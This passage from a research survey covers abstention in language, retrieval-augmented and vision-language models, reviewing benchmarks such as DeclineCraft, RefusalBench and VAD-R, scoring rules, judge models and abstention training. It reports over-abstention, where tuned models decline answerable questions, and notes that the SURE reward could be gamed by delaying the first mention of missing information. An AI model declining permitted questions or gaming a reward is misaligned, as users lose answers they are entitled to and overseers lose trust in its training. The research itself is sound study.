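| Claude Opus 5 | about 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | about 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

A model can pick the best of four options without checking whether any of them is correct. Astra chose a wrong option about 3% of the time when the correct one was available, but 26% of the time when it wasn't. Sol answered more than half of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but almost never abstained when the correct option was missing.

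Only Astra's and Fable's increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible. The test also didn't vary reasoning effort. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 abstained less on robot-planning tasks with images as its reasoning effort rose.

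### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it failed to detect the problem, or despite detecting it. Gu and colleagues used a judge model to distinguish these cases by reading the reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected missing information in 45.3% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. If both models had abstained whenever they detected missing information, they would still have answered about half of the unanswerable questions.

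Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied the second case in five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems made unanswerable by edits such as deleting a key quantity or adding an impossible condition. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. They found two kinds of failure:

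- Hallucinated answer: The model invents what it needs. In one case, it added a $9.99 handling charge that the question never mentioned.
- Cognitive fixation: The model keeps reworking the problem until it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after noting that the problem can't be solved.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable test problems, invented an answer to 27.8% and failed to finish on 55.3%.

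To test whether the models had recognised that the questions were unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted the traces at words such as "wait" or at paragraph breaks and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. It often also gave a correct explanation when asked why the question was unanswerable. Neither result is conclusive, because a long trace gives the model many chances to answer "I don't know", and asking why a question is unanswerable reveals that it has no answer.

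They also trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, using activations from throughout the trace. Accuracy rose as reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. By then, however, the trace may already include a statement that something is missing, so the probe may not be detecting anything beyond what is in the text.

Their remedy runs the probe after each segment of the trace. If the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable passes a threshold, software inserts a warning that information may be missing, with an instruction to stop and answer "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on it. It can also end the trace early. On the test set of 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, the results were:

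| Model | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy on answerable before | Accuracy on answerable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the questions as unanswerable but lacked the confidence to abstain. The models were less confident in "I don't know" when they later failed to abstain. But the inserted warning also gives the model the probe's result, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had already recognised the question as unanswerable on its own.

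### Why long reasoning hurts

Kirichenko and colleagues varied how many tokens s1.1 could use before it had to answer, from 512 to 4,096. With more tokens, it answered more questions correctly, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The researchers suspect that training rewards favoured definite answers. A longer trace could also reduce abstention because it gives the model more opportunities to find an assumption that lets it reach an answer.

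Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models usually mention missing information within the first quarter of the trace, then continue reasoning. By contrast, in a study with 83 participants, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones well above chance. However, the participants had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which is easier than deciding unprompted to abstain.

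The researchers then trained four small reasoning models with a reward for stopping promptly, called SURE. For a trace of $n$ sentences that first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,y - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. If the model notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, it earns 0.625. Stopping after sentence 12 would earn about 0.92. But so would writing 40 sentences and delaying the first mention until sentence 34. The models didn't learn this trick. Their traces became shorter, and the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

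Abstention improved by an average of 14.7% according to the abstract and 0.175 according to the results section, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. Two simpler rewards also improved abstention. One added a penalty for every extra token, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.09. The other rewarded only correct answers and justified abstentions, and traces on unanswerable questions shortened only slightly, from an average of 1,261 tokens to 1,170, so a model can learn to abstain more often without much shorter reasoning.

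Liu and colleagues' experiments also support this. When they ended traces early without inserting the warning, fewer traces ran out of tokens, but the share ending in invented answers rose, from 16.6% to 30.3% for Qwen3-8B. Long reasoning seems to hurt mainly because training has taught the model to end with a definite answer, although s1.1's results suggest that extra length can make this worse.

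Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, used expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning trace to decide when to stop it. They compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that were more common in traces for unanswerable problems. Every 250 tokens, software divides the number of these phrases by the length of the trace so far. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software stops the model, and the developer decides whether the system should abstain or ask the user for details.

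One version sets the threshold with the conformal method from the previous section, using only answerable questions. With 199 such questions and a 5% limit on false alarms, the software records the highest phrase density in each trace and uses the 190th lowest of these values as the threshold. Xie and colleagues also deliberately tested other kinds of problems, where the 5% guarantee doesn't apply. The table shows how often each method stopped on unanswerable questions, with false alarms on answerable ones in parentheses, averaged over 12 models.

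| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases expressing doubt | 71% (5%) | 49% (6%) | 73% (3%) | 75% (3%) |
| Confidence in a trial answer | 37% (5%) | 19% (2%) | 62% (17%) | 53% (20%) |
| Trace length | 32% (5%) | 9% (1%) | 62% (21%) | 40% (13%) |

Without intervention, the models abstained on fewer than 10% of the unanswerable questions in each set, so the phrases often revealed a problem that the model ignored in its final answer. Low confidence in a trial answer was a weaker signal, which fits the ferry example, where the model is confident in a calculation based on an invented speed. Trace length was unreliable because some models don't write more for unanswerable questions.

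Xie and colleagues also tested a probe like Liu and colleagues' on two 14-billion-parameter models. On MiP and MMLU, it wrongly stopped the models on 31–41% of answerable questions. The phrase method transferred better, but it can't help when a model fills in missing information without commenting on it.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Interpretability research has mostly studied models that decline for a different reason, because they don't recognise the person or thing in the question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of active directions. Some directions responded to names the model could recall facts about, and others to names it didn't recognise. Steering along these directions changed whether a chat model declined to answer.

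The researchers had found the directions in the base model, before chat training, so they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising names. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

In 2025, Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, this suppression can lead it to invent an answer. For example, if Haiku had often seen the name of the ship *Marta Lind* in training but never its launch year, it might give a false year for that ship while correctly declining the same question about a ship it had never encountered.

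Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. The mechanism also does little to help a model notice when a question leaves out a necessary quantity. The problem about a 45 km crossing contains no unfamiliar name, so recognising names wouldn't reveal that the speed is missing.

### Training a model to decline

An early method, R-Tuning (2023), sorted training questions by whether the model already answered them correctly, then fine-tuned it to express certainty on one group and uncertainty on the other. More recent methods use reinforcement learning. Many sample several responses to the same question and compare each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

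$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes a response more likely when its $A_i$ is positive. Suppose a group of eight responses contains six errors and two abstentions. If both earn −1, the model learns nothing from the group. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The abstentions then get $A_i = 1.73$ and the errors −0.58, so training favours abstention.

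The same calculation can push a model into abstaining too often. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed three-way rewards could cause a surge of abstention early in training. Once every response to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model gets no signal to try answering again. A smaller penalty for errors wouldn't help in groups that contain only errors and abstentions, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels its size. Abstentions would get 1.73 whether the penalty was 3 points or 0.1.

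Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to abstain if it isn't. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 18.6% to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 72.4% for Qwen. Prompting the original models to check for missing information had already raised abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%, respectively. After training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they noticed a problem, partly because the format requires them to stop after a verdict of "unanswerable".

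The training also made both models decline some answerable questions, which neither had done before. DeepSeek declined 7.6% of answerable questions and Qwen 5.3%. The share answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

Judge-Then-Solve and *TruthRL* also reward different kinds of abstention. *TruthRL* rewards a model for declining when it doesn't know the answer. Judge-Then-Solve gives 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question but −1 for abstaining on an answerable one, where a wrong answer gets 0. Let $u$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable and $a$ the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable. Leaving out the terms for format, consistency and length, the average reward is $2u - 1$ for abstaining and $(1-u)a$ for answering. When $u$ is below 0.5, guessing therefore gets a higher average reward than abstaining, even if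 the model has no chance of answering correctly. A model trained this way could learn to recognise that a problem leaves out a speed it needs, but still make up a launch year it doesn't know.

A model can also decline for the wrong reason, or without telling the user what information to supply. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with one reward for abstaining and another for correctly clarifying the problem afterwards. If a question left out a ferry's speed and couldn't be answered without it, the reply "I need the ferry's speed" would earn both rewards. The training improved abstention and clarification on unanswerable questions while largely preserving performance on answerable ones.

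## Evaluating abstention in question answering over retrieved documents

Retrieved passages are a sufficient context if they contain everything a reader needs to answer the question. The *Marta Lind*'s timetable is sufficient for "When does the first crossing leave?" but not for the earlier question about how many passengers the ship holds, even if the model learned the ship's capacity in training.

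### Documents alone, or memory as well

Suppose the model learned in training that the ferry carries 400 passengers. A user supplies the timetable and asks for the capacity. Under a context-only policy, the model should reply that the timetable doesn't give it, and "400" is an error even though it is true. Under a mixed-knowledge policy, "400" is the right reply and declining is over-abstention. The policies conflict only in this case:

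| Timetable gives the capacity | Model learned the capacity | Context-only policy | Mixed-knowledge policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | Abstain | Answer |
| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

A lawyer who asks what a contract contains wants the context-only policy, while someone using a general assistant probably wants the mixed one. Every benchmark has to choose a policy, and the choice can change scores a great deal. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave nine model configurations its own questions, each with one retrieved passage, using the answer prompt from *RefusalBench* (2025), a context-only benchmark. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable ones.

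Most of the apparent severe over-abstention in the context-only figures may come from models following the context-only instruction. The search returned the source passage for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the instruction would have had to decline about half of them.

### Where unanswerable questions come from

Under a context-only policy, a researcher only has to show that the passages lack the answer. Under a mixed-knowledge policy, the researcher also has to show that the model never learned it. Benchmarks use several methods, and each has its own risk:

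- Writing questions to mislead: For SQuAD 2.0 (2018), crowd workers read a paragraph and wrote questions that it seems to answer but doesn't. Writers can fall into habits, such as adding a "not", and a model may learn to spot the habit.
- Labelling for sufficiency: Joren and colleagues (2025) took questions with known answers and asked whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer them. Strong models often made up an answer when they weren't. But because every question has an answer, a model that gives it from memory may be doing nothing wrong.
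- Generating by category: UAEval4RAG (2025) generates six kinds of unanswerable request for a given database, including questions about news too recent for it. A newer model may have learned that news in training, so the label holds only under a context-only policy.
- Editing the evidence: *RefusalBench* starts from 100 questions that every frontier model it tested answered correctly, then alters the question or passage so that the model should decline. An edit can fail to remove the answer. Human checks passed 93.1% of the items in its short-answer set and 88.3% in its multi-document set.
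- Removing the evidence: Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote questions about fictional companies, products and people, then took away the supporting documents. Training can't supply facts about a company that doesn't exist, so the two policies agree. Such questions can't test whether a model knows when to trust its memory.

DeclineCraft, a benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, instead asks about facts that are newer than both the documents and the model's training. The questions are about the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers keep adding items and creatures that players document on a wiki.

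1. The researchers saved 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The search system can use only these.
2. They also collected 170 pages that players created after that date.
3. A language model wrote a short scenario from the older pages, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. It then added a question about a fact from a related page, an older one for answerable questions and a newer one for unanswerable questions.
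4. A different model checked that the older pages contained the answer to each answerable question and didn't contain the answer to any unanswerable one.
5. The researchers read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones, including one about a creeper (a monster without weapons) that wields a diamond sword.

This left 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. The scenario makes abstention harder because it leads the search to familiar pages that don't help. Removing it raised average correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, with an increase in all ten models tested.

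A model may be able to guess the answer to a question about something later than its training data. Without any documents, GPT-OSS 120B reached 19.8% accuracy on the unanswerable questions, although its training data ended in June 2024. It probably reasoned by analogy, for instance by inferring that a new copper tool accepts the same enchantments as an iron one. Thakur and colleagues still count such an answer as a failure to abstain, because the information available to the model doesn't establish it. If the penalty for a wrong answer is small, guessing could still be the better choice under the threshold rule from the section on scoring.

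### Copper horse armour

One of the unanswerable questions asks how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. The search returns older pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Three models responded in three ways:

- Abstention: Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. It added that it would need to know whether copper horse armour exists, since the text listed only the other kinds.
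- Premise denial: Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, declared that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points. It then offered the value for golden horse armour.
- Confabulation: Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, said that the armour gives 8 points. A confabulation fills a gap in knowledge with a plausible invention. With retrieved pages, the same model abstained.

Qwen's reply is cautious in tone, and a player who had just made the armour would see at once that it was wrong. An AI agent that passed the figure on to another program might not notice the error. The list of four kinds of armour comes from an older version of the game, so it doesn't rule out a fifth kind in the current one.

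A model asked about an invented item, such as cheese horse armour, should deny that it exists. Thakur and colleagues removed invented items from their benchmark, so it can't test whether a model that abstains on copper armour can also reject a false premise. They also didn't tell models in the prompt that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, and they haven't tested whether such a reminder would reduce premise denial.

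### Counting the outcomes

An invented system might produce these results on the 1,000 questions:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Premise denial | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 answerable | 490 | 175 | 7 | 28 |
| 300 unanswerable | 0 | 75 | 45 | 180 |

The correct-abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions to which the system responds that it lacks the answer, here 180 of 300, or 60%. The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that it tries to answer, 672 of 700, or 96%. Premise denials count as attempts here because everything the answerable questions mention exists. Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly, 490 of 700, or 70%.

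No single measure is enough. A system that replies "I don't know" to everything has a correct-abstention rate of 100%. Pooled accuracy, the share of all questions on which the system did the right thing, may seem to solve this, but it can give very different systems the same score:

| | Correct abstention | Attempt rate | Answer accuracy | Pooled, 700 answerable and 300 not | Pooled, 300 answerable and 700 not |
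|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 60% | 96% | 70% | 67% | 63% |
| Never abstains | 0% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 29% |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Pooled accuracy can't distinguish the system above from one that never abstains when most questions are answerable. If most are unanswerable, a system that always abstains ranks first.

Thakur and colleagues also report a combined score, balanced F1, that doesn't depend on the mix of questions. With attempt rate $a$ and correct-abstention rate $c$, it simplifies to

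$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2 + a - c}$$

The invented system scores 0.81 and the one that always abstains scores 0. A system that never abstains scores 0.67, so the useful part of the scale is narrower than the full range. Qwen3-Next 80B scored 0.69 even though it correctly abstained on only 13% of unanswerable questions after one search. The best configuration, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning off, scored 0.90.

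A model can have an attempt rate below 100% without over-abstaining. The search returned the passage with the answer for only 91% of the answerable questions, and on the rest, a model that doesn't know the answer is probably right to decline. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) avoids this problem by counting an abstention as needless only if the same model answers the question correctly when given good passages.

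### Who labels the responses

Evaluating abstention requires deciding whether a response such as "The context doesn't mention it, but there is no such item" counts as an abstention. With 40 configurations and thousands of responses, another language model usually does the labelling. In DeclineCraft, Gemma 4 26B-A4B is given each question and response and labels the response as an abstention, a denial or an answer. Three people independently labelled 70 of the same responses, and the model's label matched the one chosen by at least two of them in 96% of cases.

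The people agreed with one another much less. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.57 between pairs of people and 0.74 between the judge and each person. Most of the disagreements were over responses that gave the abstention sentence from the prompt and then denied the premise. The judge's labels are therefore least certain on the distinction between abstaining and denying the premise, which the main measure depends on. The 70 responses contained equal numbers of each label, so the judge's accuracy on the responses that models normally give may not be 96%.

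In a larger check of 1,008 responses, two judges from other model families agreed with Gemma 92.8% and 86.8% of the time. Grading the answers was harder than labelling the responses. Three judge models ranked the systems almost identically, but their average accuracy scores differed by up to 12.1 percentage points. Small differences between published accuracy figures therefore mean little unless the same judge was used.

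Benchmarks differ in how they validate their judge models. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports 84% agreement between its judge and people. Itai and colleagues rely on earlier studies of judge models instead of checking their own. Setiawan needs no judge for abstention because software forces each response into a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain". This removes labelling errors, but the form can't record that a response denies the question's premise.

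### Retrieval, extra searches and reasoning

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, which made 40 configurations. In single-shot retrieval, the system searches once and gives the model five passages. In iterative retrieval, the model first judges whether the passages are sufficient and can ask for up to two more rounds. The averages were:

| | No retrieval | Single-shot | Iterative |
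|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answered | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. It usually raised the attempt rate too, so the models hadn't simply become more cautious. Pages about other kinds of horse armour probably make the gap easier to see. The prompts may also have contributed, because the version with retrieval included an instruction to decline if "the provided context or your own knowledge" lacked the answer. A model could interpret this as the context-only policy and decline whenever the context lacks the answer.

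Letting the model search again lowered correct abstention significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and added less than a percentage point to average accuracy. One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature the older pages don't mention. GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search. After more searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, claimed the two were the same creature, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

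Some of this decline may come from the amount of text. Across 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from one search, and 44.9% with iterative retrieval. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from the effects of the new queries or of asking the model to assess its own evidence.

Better search didn't improve abstention either. In another test, all 12 models correctly abstained more often with plain keyword search than with the default search, which combines keywords with similarity of meaning, but they were less accurate. Rewriting the query and reranking the results lowered average correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8% and raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. Few of the differences for individual models were significant. One possible reason is that a search system good at finding the right page is also good at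 finding the nearest lookalike when the right page doesn't exist.

Without documents, reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points across the 13 models that can run with or without it, and the drop was significant in 8 of them. Of the lost abstentions, 54.6% became premise denials and the rest became answers. With a single search, the average effect was close to zero because reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduces abstention therefore doesn't hold for every model once it has documents.

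Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention after a single search. The size comparison included only 20 models, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.45 to be significant. The result therefore can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

### Premise denial under a lenient rule

Some benchmarks would accept "there is no such item" as a way of declining. When Thakur and colleagues recounted their results on that basis, the findings about retrieval held up, but those about reasoning and release date didn't:

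| | Only admitted ignorance counts | Premise denial also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot retrieval against none | Higher in 38 of 40 | Higher in 32 of 40 |
| Iterative against single-shot | Lower in 30 of 40 | Lower in 22 of 40 |
| Reasoning without retrieval, 13 models | Lower in 8, higher in none | Lower in 3, higher in 5 |
| Release date, 27 models | No significant association | Newer models higher (correlation 0.47) |

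The scoring rule also changes how model families compare. After one search, Command A correctly abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Counting denials as abstentions raises these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%. A developer who used the lenient score could conclude that Qwen3.5 is as good as Command A at recognising gaps in its knowledge, when it often claims that unfamiliar things don't exist. The strict rule also has a drawback, since it gives a denial the same zero as an invented number. Publishing the three categories separately avoids having to choose between the two rules.

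### Models tuned to abstain

Training a model to abstain more does raise its correct-abstention rate. Thakur and colleagues tested two versions of Trust-Align, a method that trains models to answer only from retrieved documents, and Abstain-R1, which we met as a method for training a model to decline and explain what is missing. After a single search, the results were:

| | Correct abstention | Attempt rate | Answer accuracy |
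|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untuned | 35.7% | | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 57.0% | | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |

Thakur and colleagues compare these models with a trade-off frontier, which is the highest correct-abstention rate that any of the other 40 configurations achieved at or above each attempt rate. They conclude that tuning moves models along the frontier, not beyond it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash matches Abstain-R1's correct-abstention rate while attempting more of the answerable questions.

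The choice of policy explains much of Trust-Align's poor result. Trust-Align was trained to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, but DeclineCraft penalised it for not answering from memory in those cases. On the questions it attempted, it was about as accurate as the untuned models.

Abstain-R1's gain comes largely from its prompt. With the same prompt, the untuned 3-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training raised correct abstention by 12 percentage points and lowered the share of answerable questions attempted by about 3. For a model of that size, this looks like a real improvement in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, though other models do just as well.

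Itai and colleagues found a similar tension in models without special tuning. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy on their abstention questions, 95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English, but it also declined the largest share of answerable questions, an average of 25.9% over the two languages. GPT-4.1 mini declined only 2.8% but scored 78.3% in Japanese and 86.7% in English on the abstention questions. Over-abstention can also come from weak reasoning, which is how Itai and colleagues explain why Llama 3.1 8B declined 21.3% of the answerable questions. Models also tended to abstain when they received a large table in separate, shuffled pieces. The set has only 54 answerable questions per language, so a single question changes a model's rate in that language by nearly two percentage points.

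### Passages that are sufficient and false

A passage can contain a complete answer that is wrong. To test this, Setiawan edited true passages. For example, one question asks who sang a particular song, and its supporting passage is about the singer Tami Lynn. Software replaced her name with "Anne Archer", producing a fluent passage that supports a false answer, and placed it among four passages that contain no answer. For comparison, Setiawan also asked the same questions with only unhelpful passages and with good ones.

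Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered under five procedures:

- Basic prompt: Answer using only the context.
- Abstention prompt: The same, with an instruction to abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information.
- Reasoned abstention: The same, but the model first reasons about whether the context is sufficient.
- Conflict check: The model also answers from memory. If it is at least 50% confident and the two answers differ, the system abstains.
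- Contradiction check: A separate classifier tests whether any retrieved passage contradicts the model's answer from memory. If one does, the system abstains.

| | Answered, false passage | Answered, good passages | Needless abstentions, good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0%, by definition |
| Reasoned abstention | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
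| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

When all the passages were unhelpful, the abstention prompt kept the answer rate at or below 1%. With the false passage, the rate averaged 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% gave the true answer. Setiawan concludes that these prompts make a model check whether the context is sufficient but not whether it is correct.

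The models were told to use only the context, and the context contained an answer. A model that replied "Anne Archer" was therefore following its instructions, yet the benchmark counts any answer to these questions as a failure. To notice that this answer was false, the model would have had to consult its own memory, which it had been told to ignore. The two checks use that memory to reject answers, and they discard many good ones because it is so unreliable. Without documents, the three models answered only 12% of these questions correctly. If the model's memory contains the same falsehood as the passage, neither check will catch it.

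The results for unhelpful passages seem to contradict DeclineCraft, where models with a single search failed to abstain on 44% of the unanswerable questions. But those models could use their own knowledge, so they had to judge what they knew as well as what the passages contained. When Thakur and colleagues used a context-only prompt, their models also declined nearly everything they should have, so recognizing that the documents lack an answer seems to be fairly easy when it is the only task.

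*RefusalBench*, which is also context-only and covers more than 30 model variants, shows that this has limits. According to Setiawan, models' refusal accuracy was below 50% on the benchmark's multi-document questions. The benchmark's edits can be subtler than removing the evidence, and its scoring is stricter. A model has to choose a refusal code that matches the specific fault, so it gets no credit for declining for the wrong reason. A low score could therefore mean that a model answered when it should have declined, or that it declined but misdiagnosed the problem.

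### When search lowers abstention

Xie and colleagues report that search makes abstention worse, whereas a single search improved it in DeclineCraft. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool that they could use up to ten times. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered average abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. Abstention by the other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on average.

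The results probably disagree mainly because the questions are of different kinds. Xie and colleagues ask who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay and what the capital of Georgia is, without saying whether they mean the country or the US state. A model can detect the problem from the question alone, and no document will supply the answer, so search can only add material that makes an answer look possible. Copper horse armour, by contrast, sounds ordinary, and a model may need the older pages to recognise that its information doesn't extend that far. The scoring also differs, because a reply that tigers don't lay eggs is correct, while a reply that copper horse armour doesn't exist is unfounded.

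The two studies agree about repeated searching. As Xie and colleagues raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19, its accuracy jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention rate kept falling. More reasoning effort also lowered the abstention rate, but only from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions.

Abstention also depends on what the search returns. A judge model sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none. Models abstained 16–20% of the time when the search returned only the first kind, and 89–99% of the time when it returned only the second. People seldom write about what nobody knows, so the second kind made up only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions.

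This comparison doesn't prove that the warnings cause the abstentions. Models may recognise some questions that have attracted warnings, such as famous unsolved problems, without help. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial warning documents to the collection for each question, average abstention in six models rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, though the search may often have failed to return them. Putting examples of appropriate abstention in the prompt raised abstention to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.8 points.

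## Abstention in vision-language models when visual evidence is missing

A photograph may not show what is needed to answer a question because the relevant object is hidden, outside the frame or too blurred to make out, or because the question doesn't fit the picture. A vision-language model can still answer fluently, since it learned from text what such scenes usually contain.

Suppose a passenger photographs a table in the *Marta Lind*'s café and asks what is to the right of the plate. The photo shows a fork on the left of the plate, but a menu card hides the space on the right. In the model's training text, a knife nearly always lies opposite a fork, so the model might give "a knife" a probability of 0.9 and give that answer in nine of ten samples. The photo doesn't show what is behind the card, so the model's confidence can't come from seeing a knife there. A sentence mentioning a plate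 and a fork would probably have produced the same answer.

The answer may be right nine times in ten, in which case 90% confidence would be calibrated. Whether the model should give that answer is a policy choice, as it is with retrieved documents. For a blind passenger who wants to know what the photo shows, the most useful answer would be that a card hides the spot but there is probably a knife behind it. In all the abstention benchmarks below, the criterion is whether the picture itself supports an answer.

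### How benchmarks make questions unanswerable

The way researchers create an unanswerable item can reveal that it is unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tests four benchmarks for this problem, using probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One probe used only the question and any answer options, and the other used only the image. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with its highest accuracy on any part of the benchmark in parentheses.

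| Benchmark | Source of unanswerable items | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | Edited questions, such as a swapped noun, or mismatched images | 54% (61%) | 53% (58%) |
| MM-UPD | Missing correct option, or options or an image that don't fit the question | 90% (over 99%) | 54% (75%) |
| TUBench | Blanked cells, in its questions about tables | 69% (78%) | 61% (over 99%) |
| VAD-R | Questions that a natural photograph leaves open | 48% (50%) | 48% (49%) |

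The image-only probe succeeds on TUBench without seeing the question because some tables have blank cells. A model could therefore score well by declining to answer whenever a table has blank cells, even though real users also ask about the filled ones.

MM-UPD's high question-only score is probably less of a flaw. In one of its three parts, the answer options don't fit the question, such as a list of cities for a question about colour. A model should notice this without the image, so these items test abstention fairly but don't test vision.

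He and Chen built VAD-R to avoid such cues. A language model wrote questions about detailed photographs, and the researchers dropped those whose labels a probe could predict from the question alone. Another model then checked the 4,066 remaining "unanswerable" questions against the photographs and passed only 926. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852. A manual check of 100 test items found 93% of the annotations correct. The question-only score is near chance partly because the filter used activations from the same model as the final test. Another model might find cues that this one missed.

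### Declining with and without a prompt

Many benchmarks offer "unanswerable" as an option, which signals that the model may decline, but this isn't always enough to make it do so. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA 1.6, an older model with 7 billion parameters, chose this option for only 33.2% of UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions. Adding an instruction to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised this to 93.8%, but reduced the model's accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%.

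He and Chen compared two other conditions on VAD-R. In the first, they gave models only the image and the question. In the second, they prompted models to judge whether the question was answerable, yes or no.

| | Unanswerable: declined unprompted | Unanswerable: recognised when asked | Answerable: attempted unprompted | Answerable: recognised when asked |
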